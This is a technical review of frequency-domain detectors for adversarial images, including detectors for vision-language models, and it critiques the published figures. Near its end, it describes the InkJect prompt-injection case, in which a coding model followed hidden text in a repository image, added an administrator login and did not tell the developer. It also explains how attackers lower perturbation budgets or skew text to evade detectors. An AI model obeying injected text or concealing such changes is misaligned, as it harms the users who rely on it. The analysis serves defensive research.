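The two halves of each spectrum mirror each other, so only 1,542 of the 3,072 magnitudes can be distinct, and the rest are duplicates. The weights can be positive at some frequencies and negative at others, so the weighted sum can roughly measure whether the finest waves are stronger than expected from the rest of the image, which is the comparison needed for smooth and textured images.

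More flexible classifiers did no better than logistic regression. On FGSM images, it was 98.1% accurate, against 97.8% for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and 72.5% for a method that compares each spectrum with its nearest neighbours.

Harder and colleagues ran three attacks with ε = 0.03 (just under 8/255): FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. They also ran the two minimal-change attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

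| Attack | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| BIM | 97.8% | 94.1% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% | 62.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.1% | 54.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 93% of the PGD images, and its precision (the share of flagged images that were attacked) implies a false-positive rate of about 6%. It caught 53% of the DeepFool images and flagged about 40% of the clean ones, which is little better than chance.

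### Why the smallest perturbations escape

The gap in the table follows the size of the perturbations. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Raval and colleagues, 2021) reports the difference between clean and attacked versions of ten ImageNet pictures as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is logarithmic. Converted to brightness steps, the typical change was about 7.5/255 for FGSM, 2.5/255 for PGD, and 0.7/255 for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Changing half of the pixel values by a single step would produce that last figure. Random noise of that strength would raise the power at frequency 112 by about 0.1% in the textured image from the previous section and by about 3% in the smooth one.

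For CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues divided the total change by the total brightness. DeepFool's changes came to about a thirteenth of FGSM's, and Carlini-Wagner's to about an eighteenth. (Only the ratios are usable. The absolute figure for FGSM is roughly fifty times too small for an attack that moves nearly every pixel value by 0.03.)

They also tried a stronger detector, a convolutional network that receives magnitude, phase and a map of local entropy, which measures how random the pixels in each small neighbourhood are. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 72.6% on DeepFool images and 62.6% on Carlini-Wagner images, compared with 59.0% and 54.7% for Harder and colleagues. On 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet images, accuracy was still 98.8% for FGSM and 96.7% for PGD, but it fell to 51.8% for DeepFool and 50.7% for Carlini-Wagner.

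Shah and colleagues attribute the fall to image size. Their ImageNet images have 268,203 pixel values, while CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. Small coordinated changes add up, so each change can be smaller when there are more pixel values to alter.

A shortage of training data does not seem to explain the poor detection of DeepFool images. In the doctoral thesis *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, Lorenz trained the SpectralDefense input detector on 44,000 ImageNet examples. Its AUROC on DeepFool was still at chance level, at 50.0% with logistic regression and 49.9% with a random forest.

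Perturbation size also explains how well the detector transfers between attacks. Harder and colleagues trained it on one of FGSM, BIM and PGD and tested it on another. The AUROC depended almost entirely on the test attack. Whichever of the three the detector had trained on, it scored 99.7–99.8% on FGSM, 97.3–97.8% on BIM and 97.5–97.9% on PGD. All three attacks had the same ε, but FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε. The results for transfer between DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were 55.3% and 59.3%. Harder and colleagues did not test transfer from FGSM, BIM or PGD to these two attacks, which make smaller perturbations.

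### Phase

Harder and colleagues repeated the experiment using phases instead of magnitudes, and accuracy dropped to between 50.5% and 52.8% for all five attacks. They concluded that phase is less helpful than magnitude. But logistic regression is a poor test of phase. Phase is an angle, so values just above −π and just below π describe nearly the same wave, yet logistic regression multiplies both by the same weight, which gives them opposite effects on the classifier's score. Phase also changes whenever an object moves sideways, and a perturbation can shift it in either direction.

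Shah and colleagues' convolutional network compares each phase value with its neighbours in the spectrum and across colour channels. With phase alone, it reached 93.4% on ImageNet for FGSM and 90.9% for PGD, about the same as with magnitude alone (91.2% and 91.1%). The dataset and the attacked model also differ between the two studies, but phase clearly can carry a signature of large perturbations. Neither phase nor magnitude was useful for detecting DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

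### The mid-frequency claim

To find out which frequencies matter, Harder and colleagues split the spectrum's positions, numbered 0 to 31, into quarters and trained the detector on each quarter alone. For BIM, the middle two quarters were nearly sufficient, while the first and last were nearly useless. They took this as evidence that adversarial attacks are a mid-frequency rather than a high-frequency phenomenon.

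In an ordinary Fourier transform, frequency doesn't run from coarse at array position 0 to fine at position 31, as that reading requires. Along an axis of 32 pixels, the highest frequency is 16 cycles, and each frequency between 0 and 16 appears twice, once in each half of the spectrum. Frequency zero comes first unless someone shifts it to the middle.

| Positions | Frequencies if zero comes first | Frequencies if zero is in the middle | AUROC for BIM |
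|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0 to 7 | 16 to 9 | 53.8% |
| 8–15 | 8 to 15 | 8 to 1 | 98.0% |
| 16–23 | 16 to 9 | 0 to 7 | 98.5% |
| 24–31 | 8 to 1 | 8 to 15 | 59.0% |

In both orders, the two outer quarters contain nearly the same frequencies, and so do the two inner quarters. The scores within each pair are also close, at 53.8% and 59.0% for the outer quarters and 98.0% and 98.5% for the inner ones. If the bands had run from coarse to fine, the first and last would have held quite different information, and there would be no reason for their scores to match. The same pairing appears with DeepFool, at 50.3% and 50.7% for the outer quarters and 60.9% and 62.6% for the inner ones.

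The experiment probably compared low frequencies with high ones, but it is unclear which quarters of the spectrum were which. The useful quarters are the high frequencies, from about 8 to 16, if the zero frequency comes first, and the low frequencies if it is in the middle. The scores fit either order. Harder and colleagues' published algorithm has no shifting step, which suggests that zero comes first, but their pictures of spectra must be shifted because the high frequencies are in the corners. In those pictures, the changes from FGSM, BIM and PGD are clearest at high frequencies, where clean images have little power.

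The detector most likely relies on high frequencies, contrary to the original claim. This is inferred from the symmetry and the algorithm and has not been confirmed in the code. Retraining the detector on rings at a known distance from zero frequency would show whether the inference is correct.

Lorenz repeats the mid-frequency claim and reports the same BIM figures. The thesis also tests AutoAttack and reports 68.5% and 76.8% for the outer quarters and 99.9% for both inner ones. These results show the same pattern, and the same doubt applies to them.

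### AutoAttack with smaller budgets

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, used the input detector on AutoAttack. They argued that its usual budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even a simple detector catches nearly all of the resulting images. Lorenz's thesis gives the figures for smaller budgets as well. These are the results for the random forest, trained and tested at the same ε, with a Wide ResNet (a convolutional network) as the target:

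| ε | CIFAR-10: attacks that succeed | CIFAR-10: AUROC | ImageNet at 64 × 64: attacks that succeed | ImageNet at 64 × 64: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 89.5% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 96.6% | 100% | 74.6% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.1% | 100% | 59.8% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 75.1% | 99.95% | 52.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 54.2% | 98.4% | 49.3% |

Reducing ε to avoid detection soon makes the attack less successful on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet an attacker can reduce it to 1/255 with almost no loss of success, while the detector performs near chance. The attacker only has to change this setting and doesn't need to know anything about the detector. The half-level perturbation in the bottom row is less practical, because an ordinary image file stores only 256 whole brightness levels.

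Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet does not isolate the effect of image size, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Lorenz also tested the same celebrity photographs at different sizes, using a separate network for each size to sort them into four hair colours.

| Image size | AUROC at ε = 8/255 | Attacks that succeed at ε = 1/255 | AUROC at ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 80.6% | 27.7% | 49.2% |
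| 64 × 64 | 92.9% | 69.9% | 49.7% |
| 128 × 128 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 49.2% |

Lorenz and colleagues found that fewer AutoAttack images got past the detector at ε = 8/255 as the images got larger, and concluded that gradient-based attacks become easier to detect at higher resolutions. That is true if the attacker keeps ε fixed. But larger images let the attacker succeed with a much smaller ε, at which the detector does no better than chance.

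A defender also has to guess in advance how large the attacker's perturbations will be. Lorenz trained the random forest on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 and tested it at 1/255, where it missed 89% of the attacks. When trained at 1/255, it missed 93% of attacks at 8/255, although these leave a much stronger trace. On ImageNet at 64 by 64, a detector trained at 1/255 scored the attacked image above the clean one in 86% of pairs at 8/255, but it still missed 99% of the attacks because its threshold was in the wrong place.

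Adversarial training pushes perturbations towards low frequencies. In one test, this shift weakened the spectral signature that detectors rely on but did not remove it. Lorenz attacked an adversarially trained Wide ResNet with AutoAttack at 8/255, and the attack succeeded on only 27% of the images. The random forest's AUROC was 97.9%, compared with 99.3% in the same test on a normally trained network. Logistic regression's AUROC fell further, from 96.7% to 90.0%.

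### A headline of 99.3%

An early workshop paper on these AutoAttack experiments, which Lorenz later worked into the thesis, reported a detection accuracy of 99.3% on full-sized ImageNet images at ε = 8/255, but that figure is actually recall. The F1 score for the same test was only 87.1%, and we can use the two figures to calculate how many clean images the detector wrongly flagged.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, write R for recall and q for the false-positive rate. Precision is then R/(R + q), and

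$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+R+q}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad q=\frac{2R}{F_1}-R-1$$

With R = 0.993 and F1 = 0.871,

$$q=\frac{1.986}{0.871}-1.993\approx 0.287$$

The detector catches 993 of 1,000 attacked images but wrongly flags about 287 of 1,000 clean ones, so its overall accuracy is about 85%. If its accuracy were really 99.3%, its F1 score would also be about 99.3%.

Lorenz and colleagues reported both F1 and the share of missed attacks for several datasets, so the same calculation gives their false-positive rates. For the random forest detecting AutoAttack at 8/255, the rate is about 8% on CIFAR-10, 34% on ImageNet at 32 by 32 and 39% on ImageNet at 64 by 64. A service that screens mostly clean images could not use the ImageNet detectors at these thresholds.

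The attack success rate under defence, the measure that Lorenz and colleagues recommend, also leaves out false positives. It is the share of attacks that fool the classifier multiplied by the share that the detector misses, so a detector that flagged every image would reduce it to zero. On ImageNet at 32 by 32, their logistic regression detector missed only 0.33% of DeepFool images, but its F1 of 66.6% implies that it also flagged 99.7% of the clean ones. For this result, they put an asterisk in the table instead of a success rate.

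In Lorenz's thesis, the detector trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the small celebrity pictures caught every AutoAttack image, which Lorenz counts as strong transfer between datasets. However, its AUROC was 55.7%, which means it also flagged at least 44% of the clean pictures, and possibly nearly all of them. Each clean picture it let through must have scored below all the attacked ones, so the share let through cannot exceed the AUROC.

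### Should a benchmark attack be hard to detect?

Lorenz and colleagues argued that researchers should stop treating AutoAttack at 8/255 as the main measure of robustness. On CIFAR-10, with a random forest as the detector, DeepFool got 53% of its images past both the detector and the classifier, Carlini-Wagner got 43% past, and AutoAttack at 8/255 got none past. They also said that other attacks outperform AutoAttack even at its best ε. This held for the random forest on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack did best at 1/255 and got about 15% of its images through. It did not hold for the same detector on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, where AutoAttack at 1/255 got 55% through, compared with 48% for DeepFool and 46% for Carlini-Wagner.

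*RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the public ranking based on AutoAttack, was designed to measure the robustness of models, not detectors, as accurately as a reasonable amount of computing allows. Its attacks should therefore find errors wherever they exist within the perturbation budget, whether or not a detector would notice. It also invited attacks tailored to particular defences, to stop people from tuning their models to AutoAttack alone. The criticism is much stronger as a warning to people who build detectors than as an objection to the benchmark, because a high score against AutoAttack at 8/255 shows only that a detector can find large perturbations.

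*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities besides accuracy, cites the work on AutoAttack's detectability as one reason for using FGSM and PGD in its main robustness score. A more practical reason was that AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which left little difference between them to compare. The paper still reports AutoAttack results alongside the main score because the benchmark remains important in the field.

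### FeatureLens

Later detectors have tended to combine the spectrum with other measurements. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers, nine of them from the Fourier spectrum. Three of the nine are the shares of energy in the low, middle and high bands, two describe the strength of the high band, and four describe the overall shape of the spectrum. Another 39 numbers summarise the strength and direction of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Two more describe edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image is from a reference set of clean images. A small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. The most accurate classifier tested was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

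The detector is black-box, like the SpectralDefense input detector, but its reported accuracy is far higher on Carlini-Wagner, the hardest attack. XGBoost trained and tested on Carlini-Wagner images reached 99.7%, compared with 50.7% for Shah and colleagues on ImageNet and 54.7% for Harder and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

The extra features may catch something that the spectrum misses. Alternatively, the Carlini-Wagner images may have had larger perturbations than in the earlier studies, or the attacked images may have undergone processing, such as resizing or compression, that the clean ones had not. The transfer results make a processing difference worth checking. A detector trained only on PGD images had an AUROC of 99.8% on Carlini-Wagner images, which is surprising because the two attacks' perturbations usually differ so much in size. Either a signature common to all attacks or a common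 difference in file handling would explain this result. Comparing clean images with copies passed through the same software without any attack would distinguish between these two explanations.

Accuracy in that transfer test was 91.6%, well below the AUROC, so the best threshold differed between attacks here too. The PGD-trained detector had an AUROC of 99.7% and an accuracy of 91.9% on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures that was not used in training.

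Yang and colleagues found that the share of energy in the middle band and the entropy of the spectrum were among the most influential features for XGBoost. The middle band's influence doesn't necessarily support the mid-frequency claim. If the three bands' shares add up to one, extra energy in the high band lowers the other two, and a decision tree can detect the change from any of them. Importance scores also don't measure how well the nine spectral features would do alone. When Yang and colleagues kept only the 37 most useful features of all kinds, accuracy fell by about 5%.

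They also offer a proof that clean and attacked images are separable, but it assumes most of what it needs to show. One theorem is that an attack changes the list of 51 numbers at least as much as it changes two of them, which is true of any list, and both changes could be zero. The other is that a linear classifier can separate an image from its attacked copy if the attack changes the list by more than the list varies among images of the same kind. Small perturbations are a problem because they may not meet this condition, and only measurements can establish whether they do.

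The most relevant test for vision-language models used jailbreak images, with 500 clean ImageNet pictures and 500 attacked ones at each budget. The detector's accuracy was 98.2% when the attacker had no limit, 94.8% at 64/255, 92.4% at 32/255 and 86.8% at 16/255. Even the smallest of these is twice the usual budget of 8/255. In Mia and Amini's experiments on BLIP-2, PGD at 16/255 produced about as many toxic replies as PGD at 64/255, so an attacker there would have had no reason to use the larger budgets, which this detector handles best.

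## A fixed spectral score for images sent to vision-language models

The black-box half of DE-FIVE requires no training, unlike SpectralDefense and FeatureLens, which learn from attacked images. It computes two numbers from an image's Fourier spectrum, averages them and compares the result with a threshold. Zhong and colleagues designed it to detect both kinds of malicious image sent to VLMs: jailbreak images and images that carry hidden instructions.

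### Two numbers and their average

The first number compares the energy in fine and coarse waves. With zero frequency in the middle of the spectrum, the detector draws a circle of radius 8 around it. E_low is the sum of the squared magnitudes inside the circle, and E_high is the sum outside it:

$$H_{\text{HL}}=\frac{E_{\text{high}}}{E_{\text{low}}+10^{-8}}$$

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero.

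The second number measures how evenly the image's magnitude is spread over the frequencies. The detector divides each magnitude by the sum of them all, so that the results q(u, v) add up to one, and computes

$$H_{\text{sur}}=\sum_{u,v} q(u,v)\,\ln q(u,v)$$

This is Shannon's entropy without its usual minus sign, so it is never positive. It equals 0 when a single wave holds everything and reaches its minimum, −ln(HW), when all waves are equally strong. For a 224 by 224 image the minimum is −ln 50,176, or about −10.8. The final score is the plain average:

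$$S=\tfrac12\,(H_{\text{HL}}+H_{\text{sur}})$$

The four-pixel image from earlier, with 9, 7 above 5, 3, has magnitudes of 24, 4, 8 and 0. Divided by their sum of 36, they give an entropy term of −0.85. The checkerboard perturbation raises the last magnitude from 0 to 4, which spreads the spectrum more evenly and lowers the term to −1.09. Brightening every pixel by 1 instead concentrates the spectrum and raises the term to −0.80. More dispersed spectra therefore give more negative values under the formula used by Zhong and colleagues, although they mistakenly write that the values are closer to zero.

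### The score on a textured image and a smooth one

The two 224 by 224 model images from earlier, with power falling as 1/f² (textured) and 1/f³ (smooth), show how large the two numbers are in practice. Suppose that both have an average brightness of 0.5, and that the attacker moves each pixel up or down by ε at random. Taking each magnitude as the square root of the expected power gives these values:

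| | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured: energy ratio | 0.118 | 0.121 | 0.174 |
| Textured: entropy term | −10.46 | −10.48 | −10.62 |
| Textured: score | −5.17 | −5.18 | −5.22 |
| Smooth: energy ratio | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| Smooth: entropy term | −9.49 | −9.94 | −10.56 |
| Smooth: score | −4.74 | −4.96 | −5.25 |

The noise raises the ratio and lowers the entropy term, and these changes have opposite effects on the score. The entropy term changes much more. In the textured image at 32/255, it falls by 0.16 while the ratio rises by 0.06, so the score falls.

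A threshold of −5.20 would barely separate the attacked images from the clean ones at the larger budget, but no threshold would separate them at 8/255, because the attacked smooth image still scores well above the clean textured one. The two clean images' scores differ by about eight times as much as the stronger attack changes the textured image's score.

The score also depends on an image's average brightness, regardless of any attack, because the circle of radius 8 includes the zero frequency, whose energy varies with brightness. Halving the textured image's brightness without changing its contrast raises the ratio to 0.36 and the score to −5.07. This moves the score about twice as far as the 32/255 attack does, in the opposite direction.

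Image size affects the score even more. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of waves, which lowers the entropy term by about 1.4 and the score by about 0.7. A defender therefore has to make all images the same size before computing the score. Zhong and colleagues don't give the size they used. If their clean and malicious images had differed in size, the score could have separated them without detecting any perturbation.

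### The images in the test

The hidden-instruction images come from a method in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The attacker takes a photograph and has ChatGPT write questions about it, then answer them with the slant the attacker wants. The attacker then uses PGD to alter the photograph until the target VLM gives similar answers. The user still gets a relevant description of the picture, but it may be in French, have a Republican bias or end with an advertisement. Zhang and colleagues defined twelve such objectives and used a perturbation budget of 32/255 unless they stated otherwise.

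In *VLMGuard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the twelve objectives to 25 photographs to make 300 malicious images, also with a perturbation budget of 32/255. They checked the model's answers by hand and found that between 91% and 99% of the hidden instructions worked. Zhong and colleagues reused this test set and don't mention a budget, but it was presumably the same.

A budget of 32/255 is four times the usual 8/255, so a perturbation that uses all of it has sixteen times the energy. On LLaVA, Zhang and colleagues measured an average structural similarity of 0.365 between the altered photographs and the originals, lower than the 0.474 of the JaiLIP picture for BLIP-2.

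For the jailbreak images, Zhong and colleagues followed *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023). That attack runs 5,000 steps of PGD to find a picture that makes a VLM more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. The same picture also makes the model more likely to answer other harmful requests. The 2023 paper tested budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and also no limit, in which case the attack starts from random noise instead of a photograph. Zhong and colleagues do not say which version they used for their 200 malicious images, which matters because a picture that began as noise is easy to tell from a photograph.

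### Results on LLaVA-1.6

Zhong and colleagues report the spectral score separately for one model, LLaVA-1.6. They compare it with four detectors that other researchers had developed against jailbreaks. All four need more than the image:

- GradSafe compares the model's gradients for a prompt with its gradients for known malicious prompts.
- JailGuard alters the input several times and checks whether the model's responses diverge.
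- MirrorCheck compares an image's embedding (its internal representation in a model) with the embedding of a regenerated or denoised version.
- Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds the prompt.

| Detector | AUROC, hidden instructions | AUROC, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Energy ratio alone | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Entropy term alone | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Average of the two | 86.5% | 87.3% |
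| GradSafe | 65.2% | 91.1% |
| JailGuard | 66.6% | 88.5% |
| MirrorCheck | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Perplexity | 79.7% | 69.3% |

The spectral score ranks first on hidden instructions and third on jailbreaks, behind GradSafe and JailGuard. It also needs far less compute, since it requires one Fourier transform and no calls to the model.

The spectral score is also unusually steady across the five groups of hidden-instruction objectives (language, politics, formality, spam and sentiment). Its AUROC stays between 86.2% and 86.7%, while perplexity's ranges from 62.3% for formality to 92.5% for sentiment. One would expect this steadiness from a detector that uses only pixels, because the attacker made all the perturbations with the same algorithm and probably the same budget, whatever the instruction.

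The comparison with the four other detectors is weaker than it looks. Zhong and colleagues write that they ran every method on the same test data, using the original code. However, for hidden instructions on LLaVA-1.6, 19 of their 20 scores for these detectors match those in Fang and colleagues to the second decimal place, and the other differs by 0.01. Fresh runs on a different selection of images would be very unlikely to produce the same scores, so these were most likely copied from Fang and colleagues, whose test used only five held-out photographs and their altered versions.

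Fang and colleagues also ran some of the detectors in a limited form. Their version of JailGuard made five altered copies of each image, all by random conversion to greyscale. This changes the colours but leaves most of a perturbation's pattern in place, so JailGuard's 66.6% may be a poor guide to how well the method works with stronger alterations.

### What 25 clean images can establish

The hidden-instruction test has 300 malicious images but only 25 clean ones, so each false alarm adds 4 percentage points to the false-positive rate. That is too few clean images to choose a threshold for a 1% rate. Zhong and colleagues report only AUROCs, not recall at any fixed false-positive rate.

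An AUROC of 86.5% on 25 clean and 300 malicious images has a standard error of 2.7 points by the standard formula, which gives a 95% interval from about 81% to 92%. But the formula assumes that the images are independent, and the 300 malicious ones are twelve versions of each of 25 photographs. Counting them as 25 images raises the standard error to 5.3 points, although the clean and malicious sets share the same photographs, which lowers the error by an unknown amount. The jailbreak test is more informative because it has 200 images of each kind, giving a standard error of about 1.8 points if the images are independent.

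The test may have been smaller than the paper states. The 25 clean images and 50 malicious ones for politics form 1,250 pairs, so an AUROC should be a multiple of 1/1,250, or of a smaller fraction if averaged over several runs. But nearly all the LLaVA-1.6 results that Zhong and colleagues report for their own detectors on politics, formality and spam are multiples of 1/450, to within rounding. For example, 84.00% is 378/450 and 86.22% is 388/450. Fifteen clean images and 30 malicious ones would form 450 pairs, as would 25 clean and 18 malicious. The published details don't show which images were left out, if any were.

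### Do attacks weaken high frequencies?

Zhong and colleagues justify the score by saying that adversarial perturbations markedly weaken an image's high frequencies. They attribute this finding to *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021), the workshop paper that reported 99.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

That paper contains no such finding. Its evidence about the spectrum is two maps that sum the magnitudes of the spectral differences between 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and their attacked versions. Magnitudes are never negative, so the maps show where the spectrum changed but not whether it rose or fell. The text describes strong, well-localised signals and does not mention weaker high frequencies. The paper's detectors wouldn't depend on the direction anyway, since they learn from examples which magnitudes matter. Zhong and colleagues support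 the statement that high frequencies decrease in "adversarially smoothed images" by citing a paper on judging the quality of blurred photographs, which is a different problem.

Perturbations should normally add energy at high frequencies. They weaken high frequencies only if they partly cancel the image's own waves, and nothing in PGD's objective favors that. Zhong and colleagues also assume that findings on convolutional networks carry over to VLMs because their image encoders are similar. But LLaVA's encoder is a transformer, and Nie and colleagues' measurements suggest that its attack gradient is spread almost evenly over the spectrum, so high frequencies should gain energy there too.

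A small experiment in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) supports this. Corbino attacked a photograph of peppers, changing pixel values by at most 16/255, and measured its gradient energy, which sums the squared brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and so gives most weight to high frequencies. The ratio of gradient energy to the image's total energy rose to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value after FGSM and to about twice that value after PGD. Adding a smooth wave with the same maximum change kept the ratio within 1% of its clean value.

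Recent papers on spectral detection disagree about which frequencies adversarial perturbations change. Yang and colleagues built FeatureLens on the premise that perturbations amplify high frequencies. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) states that standard attacks alter medium frequencies. It studies models that enlarge images and fill in missing detail, and notes that this process changes high-frequency content by design. A detector for these models has to distinguish genuine fine detail from malicious detail, which a fixed score based on the total amount of high-frequency content cannot do.

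The AUROCs can still be correct if the explanation is wrong, because a threshold can work whatever causes the difference. But with a wrong explanation, a defender has no sound basis for predicting which attacks the score will miss.

### The missing direction

Zhong and colleagues write that a threshold on the score separates malicious images from clean ones, but they never state which kind scores higher. A defender who guesses wrong would turn an AUROC of 86.5% into 13.5%, letting through most of the attacks and blocking most of the clean images.

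The paper's other results imply that a higher spectral score means an image is malicious, at least in the code that produced them. The complete DE-FIVE system takes a weighted sum of the spectral score and a second score that is higher for malicious images. When the spectral score has 90% of the weight, the AUROC on hidden instructions is 87.1%, close to the spectral score's own 86.5%. If malicious images had lower spectral scores, this sum would have performed far worse than chance.

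This conflicts with the printed formula. In both model images above, adding noise lowered the score because the entropy term fell by more than the ratio rose. If perturbations did weaken high frequencies, as Zhong and colleagues believe, the entropy term would rise and so would the score. But the ratio would fall, offsetting some of the rise in the entropy term, so averaging the two would be unlikely to improve on entropy alone. In both tests, averaging improved on entropy alone by about 3 points.

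A simple explanation is that the code used ordinary entropy, with the minus sign. Noise would then raise both numbers, and higher scores would mean malicious images. Another possibility is that the perturbations consisted of a few strong waves outside the circle, which could raise the ratio while making the spectrum less even. The paper links to no code, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is right.

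The gap also makes it less accurate to call the score training-free, because the defender needs some attacked images to decide whether the threshold belongs above or below the clean scores.

### Other fixed scores

Corbino's detector is the method most similar to DE-FIVE's score. Using the greyscale image alone, it divides the gradient energy by the sum of the squared pixel values and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets from clean images. This ratio is roughly the image's average squared frequency, weighted by spectral power.

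Corbino tested the score on only one photograph, which shows that it responds to attacks but not that a single threshold works for many images. On the two model images used here, the clean textured image scores about fifteen times as high as the clean smooth one. The strongest attack on the peppers raised the score only fivefold. A threshold low enough to catch that attack would also flag the clean textured image, so the detector has the same weakness as any fixed measure of high-frequency energy.

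Nie and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each image with a blurred copy of itself. They run both through CLIP's image encoder and flag the image if the two embeddings differ too much. Their method also needs no fitted classifier, but it needs the encoder, so it is not a black-box detector.

Neither detector provides a check on DE-FIVE's figures, and no one seems to have independently replicated its spectral score. Zhong and colleagues tested only static attackers and did not vary the perturbation budget, though the model images suggest that the score would lose much of its power at 8/255. Fang and colleagues tried smaller budgets on their detector, a classifier trained on the VLM's internal activations. Its AUROC on sentiment images fell only from 95.4% at 32/255 to 91.3% at 8/255.

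### Instructions written as text

An attacker can also write an instruction in an image as text. When Zhang and colleagues developed their method, this was not a practical attack on the open models they tested, because MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP could not reliably recognise even black words on a white background. This is one reason the attackers needed computed perturbations.

Current VLMs read text in images well, and the simpler attack now works on them. In 2026, IT-Online reported on InkJect, a set of attacks that the security company DeepKeep demonstrated on models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker places an image with written instructions in a public code repository, where the model finds it while working on a task for someone else. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. Following the hidden text, the model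 also added a login system with administrator credentials and didn't tell the developer.

DeepKeep hid the text either by writing it in nearly the same colour as the background, such as white on white, or by skewing it or distorting its perspective. The second method defeated security tools that scan images for words, but the VLM could still read the text.

DE-FIVE's score is poorly suited to detecting either faint lettering or skewed text in a strong colour. Faint lettering that changes 5% of an image's pixels by 2/255 has about one five-thousandth of the energy of a perturbation that changes every pixel by 32/255, and even that perturbation moved the textured image's score by only 0.05. Skewed text in a strong colour has plenty of energy, but so does the text on any road sign, receipt or screenshot. A threshold that flagged it would also flag ordinary documents, because the score does not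 depend on what the words mean.

The test set contains no written instructions of this kind, although Zhong and colleagues introduce their work with a résumé photo containing an instruction to recommend the candidate. Fang and colleagues list harmful text laid over an image among the attacks they had not tested their detector on. Catching such text requires a system that reads it at least as well as the VLM does and then judges whether it is an instruction the user would not have wanted.

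## What the model's internal response adds to the image spectrum

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations barely change an image's spectrum, but they have to change what the network computes, or the attack would fail. A white-box detector looks for that change inside the network.

### How a small change grows

A network processes an image in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes the results on. The perturbation budget limits the change to the pixels. As *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) points out, it doesn't limit the change to any later layer. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the relative change at layer l as

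$$E_l=\frac{\|f_l(x')-f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

Here f_l(x) is the list of numbers that layer l produces for the clean image x, x′ is the altered image, and the bars mean the sum of absolute values. On 30 images attacked at 16/255, the relative change at the top of the network was much larger for adversarial perturbations than for random noise. Because this kind of growth compounds, a 30% increase in the relative change at each of 16 layers would produce a total increase of about 67-fold.

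Liao and colleagues trained a network to remove adversarial perturbations from the pixels. At a perturbation size of 16/255, it removed about 62% of the pixel difference between the attacked and clean images. The classifier's later layers amplified the remaining perturbation, so its accuracy on the attacked images was 13.8%, no better than the 14.4% without any defence.

The change an attack causes inside the model grows unevenly from layer to layer. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared clean images with attacked and harmlessly transformed copies across 12 combinations of dataset and model. In 87.5% of the attacked pairs, but only 3.6% of the harmless pairs, the change grew between two neighbouring layers by more than a limit set from harmless transformations. On average, a single step between layers accounted for 70% of the total amplification in the attacked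 pairs.

These measurements need the clean original, which a detector doesn't have. Yun and colleagues avoid needing it by training small networks on clean images to reconstruct the model's middle layers from its last one. A large reconstruction error at a few layers suggests an attack.

### Spectra of feature maps

The second half of SpectralDefense uses the model's feature maps instead of the input image. Each feature map is a grid, produced by a convolutional layer, that shows where in the image one filter responded. Harder and colleagues apply the Fourier transform to every feature map in the chosen layers, list the magnitudes or the phases, and train a logistic regression on the list. As with the input detector, they train a separate regression for each attack.

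They also tested groups of layers separately on CIFAR-10. These are some of the AUROCs, with layer 0 being the image itself:

| Layers of VGG-16 | DeepFool, magnitude | DeepFool, phase | BIM, magnitude | BIM, phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 62.1% | 52.2% | 97.5% | 60.6% |
| 6–9 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| 15–19 | 70.2% | 70.0% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| 25–29 | 88.7% | 87.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
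| 40–45 | 94.8% | 94.2% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

BIM's larger perturbations are easy to detect from the start of the network, while DeepFool's become detectable only in its deep layers, as would be expected if the network amplifies them.

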